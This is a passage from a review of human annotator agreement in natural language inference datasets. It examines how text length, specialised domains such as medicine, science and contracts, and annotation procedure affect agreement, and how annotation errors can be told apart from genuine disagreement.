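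*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses much longer texts. It pairs claims from Wikipedia with the web articles cited for them, which total about 120 sentences or 1,600 words per claim. The researchers used a language model to split each claim into an average of three subclaims, and five workers judged each subclaim in the development and test sets. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 on the development set. The researchers dropped 12.5% of the development claims because at least one subclaim had no usable majority. If subclaims lack a majority independently of one another, that is about 4% of subclaims, or twice SNLI's rate. The true rate of split votes is higher, because the researchers kept subclaims on which workers split two against two between partial and no support.

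WiCE's alpha of 0.62 is lower than SALAD's 0.71, and its documents are four times as long. SALAD's annotation screen was closely modelled on WiCE's, so this is one of the better comparisons available for long texts. It still has two serious problems, both of which would widen the gap in agreement even if the documents were equally long. For WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues used a model to discard obviously supported claims, which removed 45% of the development claims remaining at that stage. SALAD's screen gave each document sentence a score for its similarity to the sentence being checked, so that annotators could find the evidence more easily.

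The premises in the ConTRoL dataset average 452 words. *Natural Language Inference in Context* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) took its 8,325 items from verbal reasoning tests used in police recruitment, medical admissions and company hiring. ConTRoL has no annotator votes, and its gold labels are the tests' own answers of true, false or cannot say. Four people with postgraduate education answered 300 of the items and matched the answer key 87% of the time. In SNLI, new annotators chose the writer's intended label about 82% of the time. Careful readers can evidently give the intended answer despite long premises when experts wrote the questions.

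The 87% needs some caution because it doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The paper reports that people were right 96%, 91% and 91% of the time on the three labels. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of these rates, so it should be at least 91%.

At least one of the four readers was right on 94.4% of the 300 items, which leaves about 17 that all four got wrong. If the readers had made errors independently at a rate of 13%, we would expect no such items. Either these questions misled all four in the same way or the answer key was wrong. In both cases the readers may have agreed with one another but not with the key, so their accuracy is a poor measure of how much they agreed.

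Liu and colleagues broke down scores by length only for models. The best model in that comparison, BART, fell from 65% on passages under 500 words to 40% on those over 3,000. People may not show the same pattern, because the researchers cut BART's input to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left out most of the text in longer passages.

DocNLI is the largest of the long-text datasets, with over 1.4 million pairs. *R2F* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that 30% of these pairs exceed 500 words and 10% exceed 1,000. DocNLI can't show whether agreement falls with length, because annotators didn't vote on most of its labels. Yin, Radev and Xiong (*DocNLI*, 2021) instead converted existing datasets. They labelled a news article paired with its human-written summary as an entailment. For the opposite label, they used software to alter the summary by replacing eight words, swapping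 five names or dates, or replacing a sentence with a machine-written one. They checked 200 of the altered summaries and found that none was true of its article. Annotators would probably agree on most of these too, but only because the changes are so heavy. Only the part of DocNLI taken from Adversarial NLI began with people judging inferences, and its neutral and contradiction labels were merged.

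### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the datasets by length of text. "At three votes" means unanimity among three annotators, converted from five where necessary.

| Dataset | Text length | Votes per item | Labels | Agreement | Comparable with SNLI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 words | 5 | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 58% unanimous; 70% at three votes | |
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 5 | Same | 58% unanimous; 70% at three votes | Yes |
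| Multiple Premise Entailment | 53 words | 5 | Same | 70% match the final label; about 75–81% on SNLI's basis | Partly: different instructions and hypotheses |
| Adversarial NLI | Mostly 20–94 words | 3 or 4, including the writer | Same | 68–72% at three votes | No: unconfirmed examples removed |
| SALAD | 396 words | 3 | Supported, partly, not supported | 70% at three votes | Roughly: uneven mix of labels |
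| ConTRoL | 452 words | None; exam answer key | True, false, cannot say | Four readers matched the key 87% of the time | No |
| WiCE | About 1,600 words | 5 | Supported, partly, not supported | Alpha 0.62 | No: different statistic, easy claims removed |
| DocNLI | 30% of pairs over 500 words | None for most pairs | Entailment, not entailment | None | No |

Only MultiNLI closely matches SNLI, and it shows no fall in agreement. Agreement is substantially lower in Multiple Premise Entailment, but there are several possible causes. SALAD has the same raw agreement as SNLI on much longer texts, but lower agreement after correcting for chance. These rows don't show that agreement generally falls steadily with length. Length could still have a moderate effect that differences in design hide or exaggerate. *Counting on Consensus* recommends publishing confidence intervals and the patterns of disagreement,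 and more of these rows would be comparable if the datasets' creators had done so.

### How length could matter

The simplest way for length to cause disagreement is that some readers miss the relevant evidence. In WiCE, a supported or partly supported subclaim rests on about two sentences out of 120. The median worker spent about five minutes on a claim and its subclaims. Reading 1,600 words in that time would require over 300 words a minute and leave no time for thinking, so many workers probably skimmed or searched for key words. Even workers who chose the majority label picked exactly the same evidence sentences for only 56% of supported subclaims and 34% of partly supported ones. Some of these differences are harmless, since an article can state a fact twice.

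The number of separate pieces of evidence may matter more than the number of words. If two readers each have a 95% chance of finding any necessary sentence, and answer "neutral" when they miss one, they agree 90% of the time when the answer depends on one sentence, 82% when it depends on two, and 76% when it depends on three. Adding irrelevant words would lower agreement only if it made the evidence harder to find. This is only a toy model, but it shows why average text length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long article may answer a question in its first line.

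Longer texts also tend to call for more inference. Kamoi and colleagues judged that 53% of a sample of WiCE subclaims required an inference about the situation, compared with 24% of claims in FEVER and 8% in VitaminC, two earlier fact-checking datasets. When an inference takes several steps, some readers will not make it. *X-PARADE* (2023) gives direct evidence of this. Its annotators compared Wikipedia paragraphs in two languages and marked each piece of information in one paragraph as present in the other, inferable from it, or new. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.66 for whether a sentence contained anything new, but only between 0.16 and 0.25 for whether it contained anything inferable.

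One disputed phrase said that the European hare "changes its behavior in spring". To infer this from the Spanish paragraph, a reader has to connect the statement that hares are solitary and fight only in the mating season with a mention elsewhere that the season is spring. The researchers reviewed 41 disputed spans that at least one annotator had called inferable. They judged that 29 were inferable and that three more depended on the reader's background knowledge. On this evidence, the annotators who saw no inference had usually missed one. The researchers were judging their own dataset, though, and accepted fairly indirect inferences.

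Long hypotheses cause a different problem, because a text can support one part and not another. In WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues labelled 18% of subclaims as partly supported. A rule that combines the subclaim labels gave the same label to 55% of whole claims. Ordinary NLI has no label for partial support, so a strict annotator will mark such a claim neutral, while a lenient one may accept it as entailed if the unsupported part seems minor. Wang and colleagues give a DocNLI example in which a five-sentence hypothesis about Hurricane Andrew is accurate except for the words "in 1989". That detail alone makes the label "not entailment", and a quick reader could easily miss it. SNLI largely avoids this problem because its hypotheses average about eight words. Splitting a long claim into parts, as WiCE does, also largely avoids it.

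Fatigue is a fourth possibility. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reviews earlier research in which crowdworkers did worse as sessions went on and tasks repeated. It also describes a collection of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá posts in which agreement fell from batch to batch, though the collection's creators did not investigate why. Longer texts would make fatigue worse if annotators label the same number of items per session, but may make no difference if they work for a fixed time and label fewer items.

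Longer texts can also make agreement easier, because they may include details that settle a question a single sentence leaves open, such as who "she" is or whether two events happened on the same day. Averages over a whole dataset combine these cases with those in which length makes agreement harder.

### Varying length within one dataset

Comparisons within a single dataset avoid many of these problems if other things don't change along with length. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Hebrew NLI dataset assembled from five sources. Two annotators checked 63 items from each source and agreed on 95% of those from a question-answering dataset and about 81% of those from two collections of summaries. Long articles may not explain the gap, because the lowest agreement, 79%, was on a source that is not a summary collection, and the sources differ in much besides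 length. With 63 items per source, a figure near 80% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Outside NLI, *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found only weak correlations between how much annotators' ratings differed and text length in characters, words or sentences. The annotators rated how subjective each of 1,000 texts was. NLI might well behave differently, because rating the overall tone of a text doesn't require finding one particular sentence in it.

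A direct test would show people the same hypothesis with either the relevant sentences alone or the whole document, and compare how often annotators agree in each case. WiCE already marks the relevant sentences, so much of the material exists. The two groups of annotators would have to be closely matched or randomly assigned, because the choice of people can easily affect agreement more than the text does. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches under the same guidelines, and the researchers attribute most of that variation to who annotated each batch rather than to the texts.

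## Agreement on specialised texts and among experts

Specialised text could lower agreement in several ways. Annotators without training in the field may have to guess. Trained annotators may understand the text but disagree about what follows from it. Labels and instructions designed for photo captions may not suit contracts or hospital notes. Low agreement on a medical or legal dataset does not by itself show which of these is responsible.

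### Experts and lay readers on the same items

*MSciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024) includes a small comparison of experts and non-experts. Its dataset consists of sentence pairs from computer science papers, with four labels instead of the usual three: entailment, contrasting, neutral, and "reasoning", where the first sentence gives the reason for the second. To estimate human performance, Sadat and Caragea gave the same random part of the test set to three people with a background in the relevant fields and three with none. Both groups received the same training. The experts matched the gold label 89.1% of the time on average, and the non-experts 79.5%.

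With three people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. The non-experts' scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points compared with 1.1 for the experts. These scores measure agreement with the gold label, not between annotators. If everyone made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong labels, two experts would agree on about 80% of pairs and two non-experts on about 65%. The real difference in agreement could be smaller, because people who lack the same knowledge may make the same mistakes.

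Something similar may have happened with clinical trial reports. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials. Four experts, including trial organisers, wrote the statements so that a report either entails or contradicts each one. Judging some of them requires medical knowledge, such as knowing that a patient who spends more than half the day in a bed or chair does not qualify for a trial that requires a WHO score below 2.

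Three volunteers then labelled 100 test items. They matched the gold label 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two annotators) of 0.83. That kappa must describe agreement among the volunteers, because with two equally common labels an 85% match with the gold label gives a kappa of only 0.70. A kappa of 0.83 means that two volunteers agreed on about 91% of items. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 75%. A typical pair of volunteers therefore both chose the opposite of the experts' label on roughly 11 of the 100 items. Their high agreement is consistent with either the volunteers missing something the experts knew or the experts' labels being wrong.

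Expertise in language seems to matter less than expertise in the subject. Hu and colleagues gave 300 test pairs from OCNLI, their Chinese dataset of ordinary text, to five undergraduates and to five linguistics PhDs who already knew the task. The linguists were unanimous on 60.6% of pairs and the undergraduates on 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The linguists matched the gold label 89.3% of the time and the undergraduates 90.3%.

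### Experts who disagree

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, created MedNLI by having doctors follow SNLI's procedure. The premises are sentences from the medical history section of hospital notes. For each one, a doctor wrote three statements about the patient, one per label. In a pilot with 552 pairs, two radiologists each labelled the pairs the other had written, and their kappa was 0.78.

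With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to 85% agreement. In SNLI, new annotators chose the writer's intended label about 82% of the time, so the two radiologists agreed about hospital notes roughly as often as crowdworkers agree about photo captions.

The doctors mostly disagreed over whether a statement was "definitely true" (entailment) or "maybe true" (neutral). One doctor would think of what is usually true, and the other would think of an exception, such as a patient who is lying or pregnant. Annotators of ordinary text also disagree about which unlikely possibilities they may ignore, and medical training evidently doesn't settle the question.

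The 0.78 covers only the pilot. Two medical residents joined the radiologists to produce the full dataset of 14,049 pairs, but Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money to collect several labels per pair. For most of MedNLI, the gold label is therefore the one that a single doctor intended.

Sadat and Caragea (2022) built *SciNLI* from neighbouring sentences in computational linguistics papers where the second sentence began with a linking phrase such as "Therefore" or "In contrast". They deleted the phrase and used it as a provisional label. Three experts then labelled each pair from the two sentences alone, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 and no majority for about 5% of pairs. A later dataset, MSciNLI, applied the same method to other areas of computer science and had a kappa of 0.71, with no majority for about 3% of pairs.

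Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, extended the method to psychology, engineering and public health and reached a kappa of 0.72. With four equally common labels, the kappas from these three datasets correspond to pairwise agreement of roughly 72%, 78% and 79%, compared with 80% for SNLI, which has three labels.

Kappa was 0.78 for psychology, 0.70 for engineering and 0.65 for public health. Shaik and colleagues suggest that texts in some fields are more complex or ambiguous than in others. But they hired different annotators for each field, who may account for the differences.

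The SciNLI paper lists 85.8% agreement for its own dataset in the same column as SNLI's 89.0%, but the two figures measure different things. SNLI's figure is the share of individual votes that match the gold label, while SciNLI's is the share of labelled pairs whose gold label matches the deleted linking phrase. The closest SNLI equivalent to the SciNLI figure is 91.2%, the share of gold labels that match the label the writer intended.

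### Labels that do not fit the text

A method of building neutral pairs can work on one kind of text and fail on another. The SciNLI method pairs two sentences from different places in the same paper, on the assumption that they are unrelated. In MSciNLI, which draws on full papers, the annotators confirmed 96.7% of these neutral labels. Shaik and colleagues took most of their sentences from abstracts, where even sentences that are not adjacent tend to be related, and their annotators confirmed only 68.3%. These annotators probably did not lack the knowledge to judge the pairs, since they confirmed over 93% for each of the other labels.

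Translation can also change a text so that its label no longer fits. OCNLI used text originally written in Chinese, and its agreement was much like SNLI's. Hu and colleagues tried four versions of the writing instructions, and unanimity ranged from 57.2% to 63.5%, compared with 58.3% for SNLI. The premises came from government reports, news, novels, talk shows and phone calls, and the annotators were university students of Chinese or other languages.

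They then tested XNLI, whose Chinese pairs are human translations of English ones and keep the English labels. Five undergraduates labelled 200 of these pairs, mixed with 200 native Chinese pairs from OCNLI. The students could also answer that the two sentences were unrelated.

| Result of relabelling | Translated pairs (XNLI) | Native pairs (OCNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| New majority matches the existing gold label | 67.0% | 84.0% |
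| All five votes match | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| At least three votes match | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Majority chose "unrelated" | 8.5% | 0% |

The native pairs are a better baseline for the 67% than 100%, which would imply that a third of the translated labels are wrong. Even on native pairs, the new majority did not match the old label 16% of the time, although five votes had set that label. Agreement was 17 points lower on translated text, with a margin of error of about eight points. Some of this gap may predate translation, since the English XNLI pairs reached a three-vote consensus only 93.0% of the time, compared with 98.0% for SNLI.

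Bad translation is still a likely cause of much of the gap. One premise in the Chinese set reads, roughly, "run Slient, run Deep, run answer", and neither an expert nor a lay reader could say what follows from it.

Climate claims have the lowest agreement among these datasets. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020) pairs 1,535 real claims about climate change with five Wikipedia sentences each. According to *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), up to five annotators judged whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and ties went to "not enough info". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33. In *FEVER* (2018), which covers general topics and uses claims written for the dataset, five annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68.

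*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) suggests that climate science is not too technical or too controversial for annotators to agree on. Its annotators judged social media claims about climate change against abstracts of scientific papers, with equivalent labels, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the training data. Agreement was far higher than with evidence from Wikipedia, even though the abstracts were more technical.

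Experience may explain part of the difference, because the same five people had already labelled an earlier version under the same guidelines. An abstract also gives a reader more context than a single sentence taken from an article. The mix of labels could matter too. If most of the Wikipedia sentences were labelled "not enough info", that alone would lower alpha.

Researchers can tailor annotation instructions closely to contracts, because contracts of one type cover the same issues. For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) wrote 17 hypotheses and applied all of them to each of 607 non-disclosure agreements. One hypothesis is that the receiving party may share some confidential information with its employees. Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses, and annotators followed guidelines with examples for each hypothesis.

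Contracts need careful reading because they may forbid disclosure to anyone and then exempt employees, sometimes pages later. Whether a company may show information to outside advisers can depend on how the contract defines "representatives".

Koreeda and Manning publish no agreement figure, so it is unclear how well their guidelines worked. A researcher in computational linguistics made the final decisions. Two crowdworkers helped by marking relevant passages in many of the contracts, but the researcher labelled most of the development set alone. The gold labels are therefore largely the reading of one person, who was not recruited as a lawyer.

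### How procedure changes the figure

Training annotators and keeping only the best tends to raise agreement. For *Co-training for Low Resource Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2024), undergraduates practised over several rounds until they agreed well enough with the researchers, then labelled pairs from SciNLI's training set. Their kappa was 0.68, compared with the original experts' 0.62. For MSciNLI, Sadat and Caragea trained seven computer science students and kept the three who agreed most often with one of the authors, between 76% and 79% of the time. The text also differed, so training may not account for all of these gains.

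Selecting people because they agree with a researcher raises agreement whether or not the researcher is right. *Counting on Consensus* makes the related point that specialists can apply legal concepts more consistently than lay people, but that a group of similar experts may share the same biases.

Detailed rules are another way to raise agreement. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied whether two or three statements proposed by a language model are together enough to prove a hypothesis. Earlier projects had just asked annotators whether the reasoning went wrong. For the new dataset, RDTE, annotators scored each statement from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and, for science questions, truth. More than 30 conditions then guided the overall score, such as a rule that a redundant statement ruled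 out the top mark.

Four of the paper's authors labelled about 1,000 items, and each item received two labels. The paper compares their agreement with the agreement in two earlier datasets, one built from the output of a system called Entailer and the other from the output of GPT-3.

| Measure, before anyone reconciled disagreements | RDTE | Entailer data | GPT-3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
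| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The raw figures may not all measure the same thing. For labels without an order, raw agreement *A* and alpha together imply a level of chance agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{A - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For the GPT-3 data this is (0.61 − 0.31)/0.69, or about 0.43. With two labels, chance agreement cannot be meaningfully below 0.5, so 0.61 is probably not the share of agreeing pairs. It could be the rate at which three or more annotators all agreed, a stricter test than agreement between two.

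The alphas do not have this problem, and RDTE's is still much higher. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the annotators had helped to develop them and the items were different.

Even with these rules, RDTE's alpha is well below SNLI's kappa of 0.70. A long set of rules can settle disputes about standards, but it also gives annotators more to overlook. Weir and colleagues attribute the vast majority of disagreements to human error, such as missing a condition or a flaw in the reasoning.

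The researchers then discussed every item whose two scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark and agreed on a single label. Adjudication like this can correct mistakes, but agreement measured afterwards would be perfect because every difference in labels had already been settled.

Annotating specialised texts can also give one person most of the influence over the labels. *ANNOTARES* (2026) covers the logical structure of German statutes, a task related to inference but different from it. Its lead author labelled the whole corpus, and other annotators labelled parts of it. When the team resolved the remaining disputes, the final label followed the lead author in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%. The lead author may well have been right, but the result is closer to an expert's opinion than to a vote. The dataset and the agreement calculation also exclude seven sentences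 that annotators had flagged as "unsure".

Dropping disputed items can raise measured agreement substantially. Sadat and Caragea kept only the SciNLI test and development pairs whose majority label matched the linking phrase, 6,904 out of 8,044. Kappa and the share of pairs without a majority imply that annotators were unanimous on about 60% of all the pairs they labelled. If every unanimous pair passed the filter, the unanimity rate among the remaining pairs would be 70%, the same as SNLI's with three votes per pair. A reader who saw only the filtered data could conclude that scientific text causes no extra disagreement.

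Removing items on which annotators disagree can also inflate the agreement between human labels and whatever researchers compare with them. In the Hebrew dataset from *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, two annotators agreed on 84.5% of 303 items, with a kappa of 0.76. The dataset's automatic labels had kappas of 0.74 and 0.84 against the individual annotators. On the 256 items where the annotators agreed, the same automatic labels had a kappa of 0.91 against the human labels.

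### For whom agreement falls

The table lists the specialised inference datasets and the annotators whose agreement each figure measures. SNLI's kappa of 0.70 is the baseline for comparison, but all the comparisons are approximate because the datasets differ in labels and selection.

| Dataset | Text | Annotators and votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Hospital notes | Two radiologists, writer and reader, on 552 pilot pairs; one label for most others | Kappa 0.78 |
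| NLI4CT | Breast cancer trial reports | Expert writers; three volunteers on 100 items | Kappa 0.83; 85% match the gold label |
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | One researcher, with help from two crowdworkers | None published |
| SciNLI | Computational linguistics papers | Three experts per pair | Kappa 0.62 |
| MSciNLI | Computer science papers | Three selected students per pair | Kappa 0.71 |
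| MISMATCHED | Psychology, engineering and public health papers | Three people with relevant background per pair | Kappa 0.72 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Climate claims and Wikipedia sentences | Up to five people per pair | Alpha 0.33 |
| ClimateCheck 2026 | Climate claims and scientific abstracts | Five experienced annotators in all | Kappa 0.73 |

The claim that specialised text lowers agreement is most plausible for lay annotators. The main evidence is the ten-point gap in MSciNLI, which comes from six people and measures how often they matched the gold label. The gap is consistent with people guessing when they don't understand a sentence, but NLI4CT shows that annotators can agree closely and still differ from the experts' answer.

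There is little evidence for the claim when annotators know the field. Their kappas in medicine and science range from 0.62 to 0.78, some lower than SNLI's and some higher. The only detailed account of their disagreements, from MedNLI, describes a dispute about strictness that also occurs among crowdworkers. The question is open in law because ContractNLI has no published agreement figure and ANNOTARES measures agreement on a different task.

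## Telling annotation error from real disagreement

A 3–2 vote can reflect annotation error or real disagreement. If the two dissenters misread the premise, there is one right answer and their votes need correcting. If both labels are defensible, a model that gives the less popular one loses a point without making a mistake. Any estimate of the highest score a model could reach therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is error.

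### One cluster of ratings or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement looks like random noise around one answer. They took 100 short sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 crowdworkers to judge each pair. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" (−50) and "definitely true" (50) instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

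If people share one underlying judgment and differ only by random error, their ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian. For each sentence pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single Gaussian and a mixture of one or more Gaussians, depending on the data. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings. A second curve that only fitted chance variation in the other ratings would make the mixture's predictions worse.

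One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and extra curves rarely made the predictions worse. In one pair with two clusters, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether something a person confesses must be true.

The 20% is only a rough guide to how often two answers are defensible. It could be too high, because ratings that pile up at one end of a slider don't form a bell curve, so a second curve can improve the fit even when there is only one group of people. A second cluster may also consist of people who all made the same mistake. The figure could instead be too low, because it excludes minorities of less than a fifth.

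People whose judgments form a single cluster may still choose different labels. If everyone thinks a hypothesis is very likely but not certain, some will call it entailment and others neutral.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Explaining a particular split requires reading the sentences. For *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a linguist sorted 400 MultiNLI pairs by the possible causes of disagreement, and a second linguist then joined to sort more. Each of the 450 pairs in the paper's table has 100 votes. In the original annotation, each pair's majority label had received only three of five votes. Disagreement over a pair can have more than one cause.

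| Class | Possible cause | Pairs | Share where at least 80 of 100 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Probable but uncertain inference | 165 | 13% |
| Sentence meaning | Meaning of a word | 124 | 18% |
| Sentence meaning | Something implied but not stated | 24 | 13% |
| Sentence meaning | Typing errors and fragments | 22 | 23% |
| Sentence meaning | Something taken for granted | 12 | 0% |
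| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether both texts refer to the same thing | 75 | 15% |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Hypothesis is a question | 15 | 20% |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Which time the hypothesis refers to | 12 | 25% |
| Annotator behaviour | Ignoring small additions | 51 | 25% |
| Annotator behaviour | Many words in common | 8 | 0% |

In one example of uncertain meaning, the premise says that someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Sixty-three annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral, presumably because a nod usually but not always signals agreement.

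The guidelines do not settle how to label a pair about Nur Jahan. The premise is that her father "served as Mughal Prime Minister", and the hypothesis is that her husband did. This is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same term of office, and neutral if the two men could have served at different times. The vote was 45 for neutral, 31 for contradiction and 24 for entailment.

In one example of annotator behaviour, the premise describes something as sounding convincing "in the mouths of" the white townsfolk of Salisbury, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The premise leaves open whose opinion this is, but most of the words match, and 68 people chose entailment. On a strict reading, those 68 are wrong, so researchers can't find errors just by looking for minority votes.

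Uncertain meaning accounts for 68% of the causes that the linguists assigned, gaps in the guidelines for 20% and annotator behaviour for 12%. These shares are approximate because the two linguists' agreement was moderate (alpha of 0.69, with credit for partial matches) and they inferred the causes from the sentences without asking the annotators. The last column of the table shows that a possible cause doesn't always lead to disagreement.

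The Sir James and Nur Jahan votes look similarly divided, but may be so for different reasons. Everyone may agree that Sir James probably thinks it's absurd, and disagree only about whether "probably" is enough for entailment. Readers of the Nur Jahan pair imagine different situations. A slider could help separate the two cases because it lets people express "probably" directly.

### Asking annotators to defend their labels

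Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked the annotators themselves. Four people, the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs that have 100 votes. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Each annotator gave one or more labels to every pair, with a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons.
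2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons for a pair without names, including their own. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know".

A label counts as valid if at least one of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it, and as an error otherwise. In the table, each label counts once per pair, however many people gave it.

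| Label | Given in round one | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 129 | 15% |

The 15% is a share of all labels, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error. The annotators gave an average of 1.76 labels per pair in the first round, and 1.50 remained after they withdrew the errors. If every pair kept at least one label, error accounts for about a third of the labels beyond the first for each pair. If a label instead counts as valid only when at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its reasons, 1.28 labels per pair remain and error's share of those extra labels is over 60%.

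Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, counted 333 pairs with more than one first-round label in the same data. At least one label was an error for 117 of these pairs. For the other 65%, at least one person still defended each label. All these rates come from pairs that researchers chose because people disagreed about them, so they would probably be lower for MultiNLI as a whole.

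Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe 188 of the pairs (37.6%) as self-identified errors. This can't be the number of pairs with an erroneous label by their definition, because there are only 129 such labels. They presumably counted every pair on which someone rejected one of their own reasons, even if the label itself did not qualify as an error.

In one of their examples of the procedure, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose entailment, giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and one chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not $5.

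In the second round, all four annotators accepted the reasons for neutral and rejected the reason for entailment, which looks like a plain misreading of the text. The annotator who had chosen contradiction also rejected their own reason for it, so that label counts as an error and only neutral remains. But two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for contradiction. The procedure can't distinguish whether the annotator who wrote it spotted a mistake or saw the argument for neutral and preferred it.

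### What the second round misses

The procedure is most likely to mistake an error for genuine disagreement when several people share it, because a label stands as long as one person defends it. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of recognising their own mistake. A wrong label then survives 30% of the time if one person gave it, 51% if two did, and 76% if all four did. People who share a misunderstanding are also less likely to notice it in each other's reasons.

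Neutral labels may hide some of these errors. The other annotators rejected 118 reasons for neutral, but the people who wrote them still accepted 92. By contrast, when people withdrew their own entailments and contradictions, the others usually rejected them too. People can easily defend the view that there isn't enough information, and they may stick to it after others have found the information. Equally, the others may be too ready to assume things that aren't stated.

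The procedure can also overcount errors. An annotator who chose a sensible label but explained it badly may later reject the explanation, and the procedure then counts the label as an error.

Vote counts are a poor substitute for this procedure. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of the 100 crowdworkers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with the 15 expected from random picking. At least one person who had proposed each of the other 65 still stood by it. The best method in this comparison ranked labels using the other three annotators' judgments of the reasons, and 47 of its top 100 were errors. The figure was 46 for GPT-4, a 2023 model that was also given the reasons.

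### Differences between items and between people

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use the same four annotators' judgments to study where disagreement comes from. They treat labelling as a measurement, in which the observed label depends on the item's true label, its difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies and passing influences such as tiredness. They also add a term for how a particular annotator reads a particular item, so that two people who disagree can each be right by their own interpretation.

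To estimate some of these effects, they modelled the chance that judge *k* accepts the label and reason that annotator *i* gave to item *j*:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + u_i + u_k + u_j + u_{ik}$$

Here *α* is the average, *u<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>k</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are the effects of the annotator, judge and item, and *u<sub>ik</sub>* allows some judges to be especially receptive to some annotators. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The model's average acceptance rate is about 91%, and the table converts the spread of each effect into percentages.

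| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Acceptance one standard deviation either side of average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 76–97% |
| Item | 0.97 | 78–96% |
| Pairing of annotator and judge | 0.48 | 86–94% |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.13 | 89–92% |

The person judging a label matters about as much as the item it belongs to, and the label's writer hardly matters. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth, but by their own criterion the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They expect individual interpretation to produce much more variation between annotators and between pairings than between items, and here both are smaller than the variation between items.

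The large judge effect could also just mean that some people are stricter about what counts as a good reason. The 16 pairings include the four in which people judged their own work, so part of the pairing effect may come from people favouring their own reasons. With only four people, all the estimates of how people differ are uncertain.

A second model, which predicts how often people reject their own labels and reasons, is more relevant to the error rates. The rejection rate depends heavily on the person and almost not at all on the item. It is typically about 7%, but ranges from 2% to 21% within one standard deviation either side. So the 15% error rate partly reflects how willing these four people were to change their minds, and another four could produce a quite different figure.

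### Whether both texts describe the same event

All five annotators of one SNLI pair agreed that a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts a man driving down a lonely road. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out that the sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Without that assumption, they are probably about different drivers on different roads, and the label would be neutral.

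The annotators made no mistake here, since each SNLI pair is treated as two captions of a single photo. But their unanimous vote shows that they applied the same convention, not that "contradiction" is the right label for someone who finds the two sentences in unrelated documents.

This matters when people use inference models to check facts. Chen and colleagues paired claims with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, mostly from pages about something else, and labelled 1,143 pairs themselves. Only 66 were contradictions, while 905 were neutral. A model trained on five inference datasets found 92% of the contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled contradictions were correct. The researchers made the test hard by keeping only pairs that another model had labelled entailment or contradiction.

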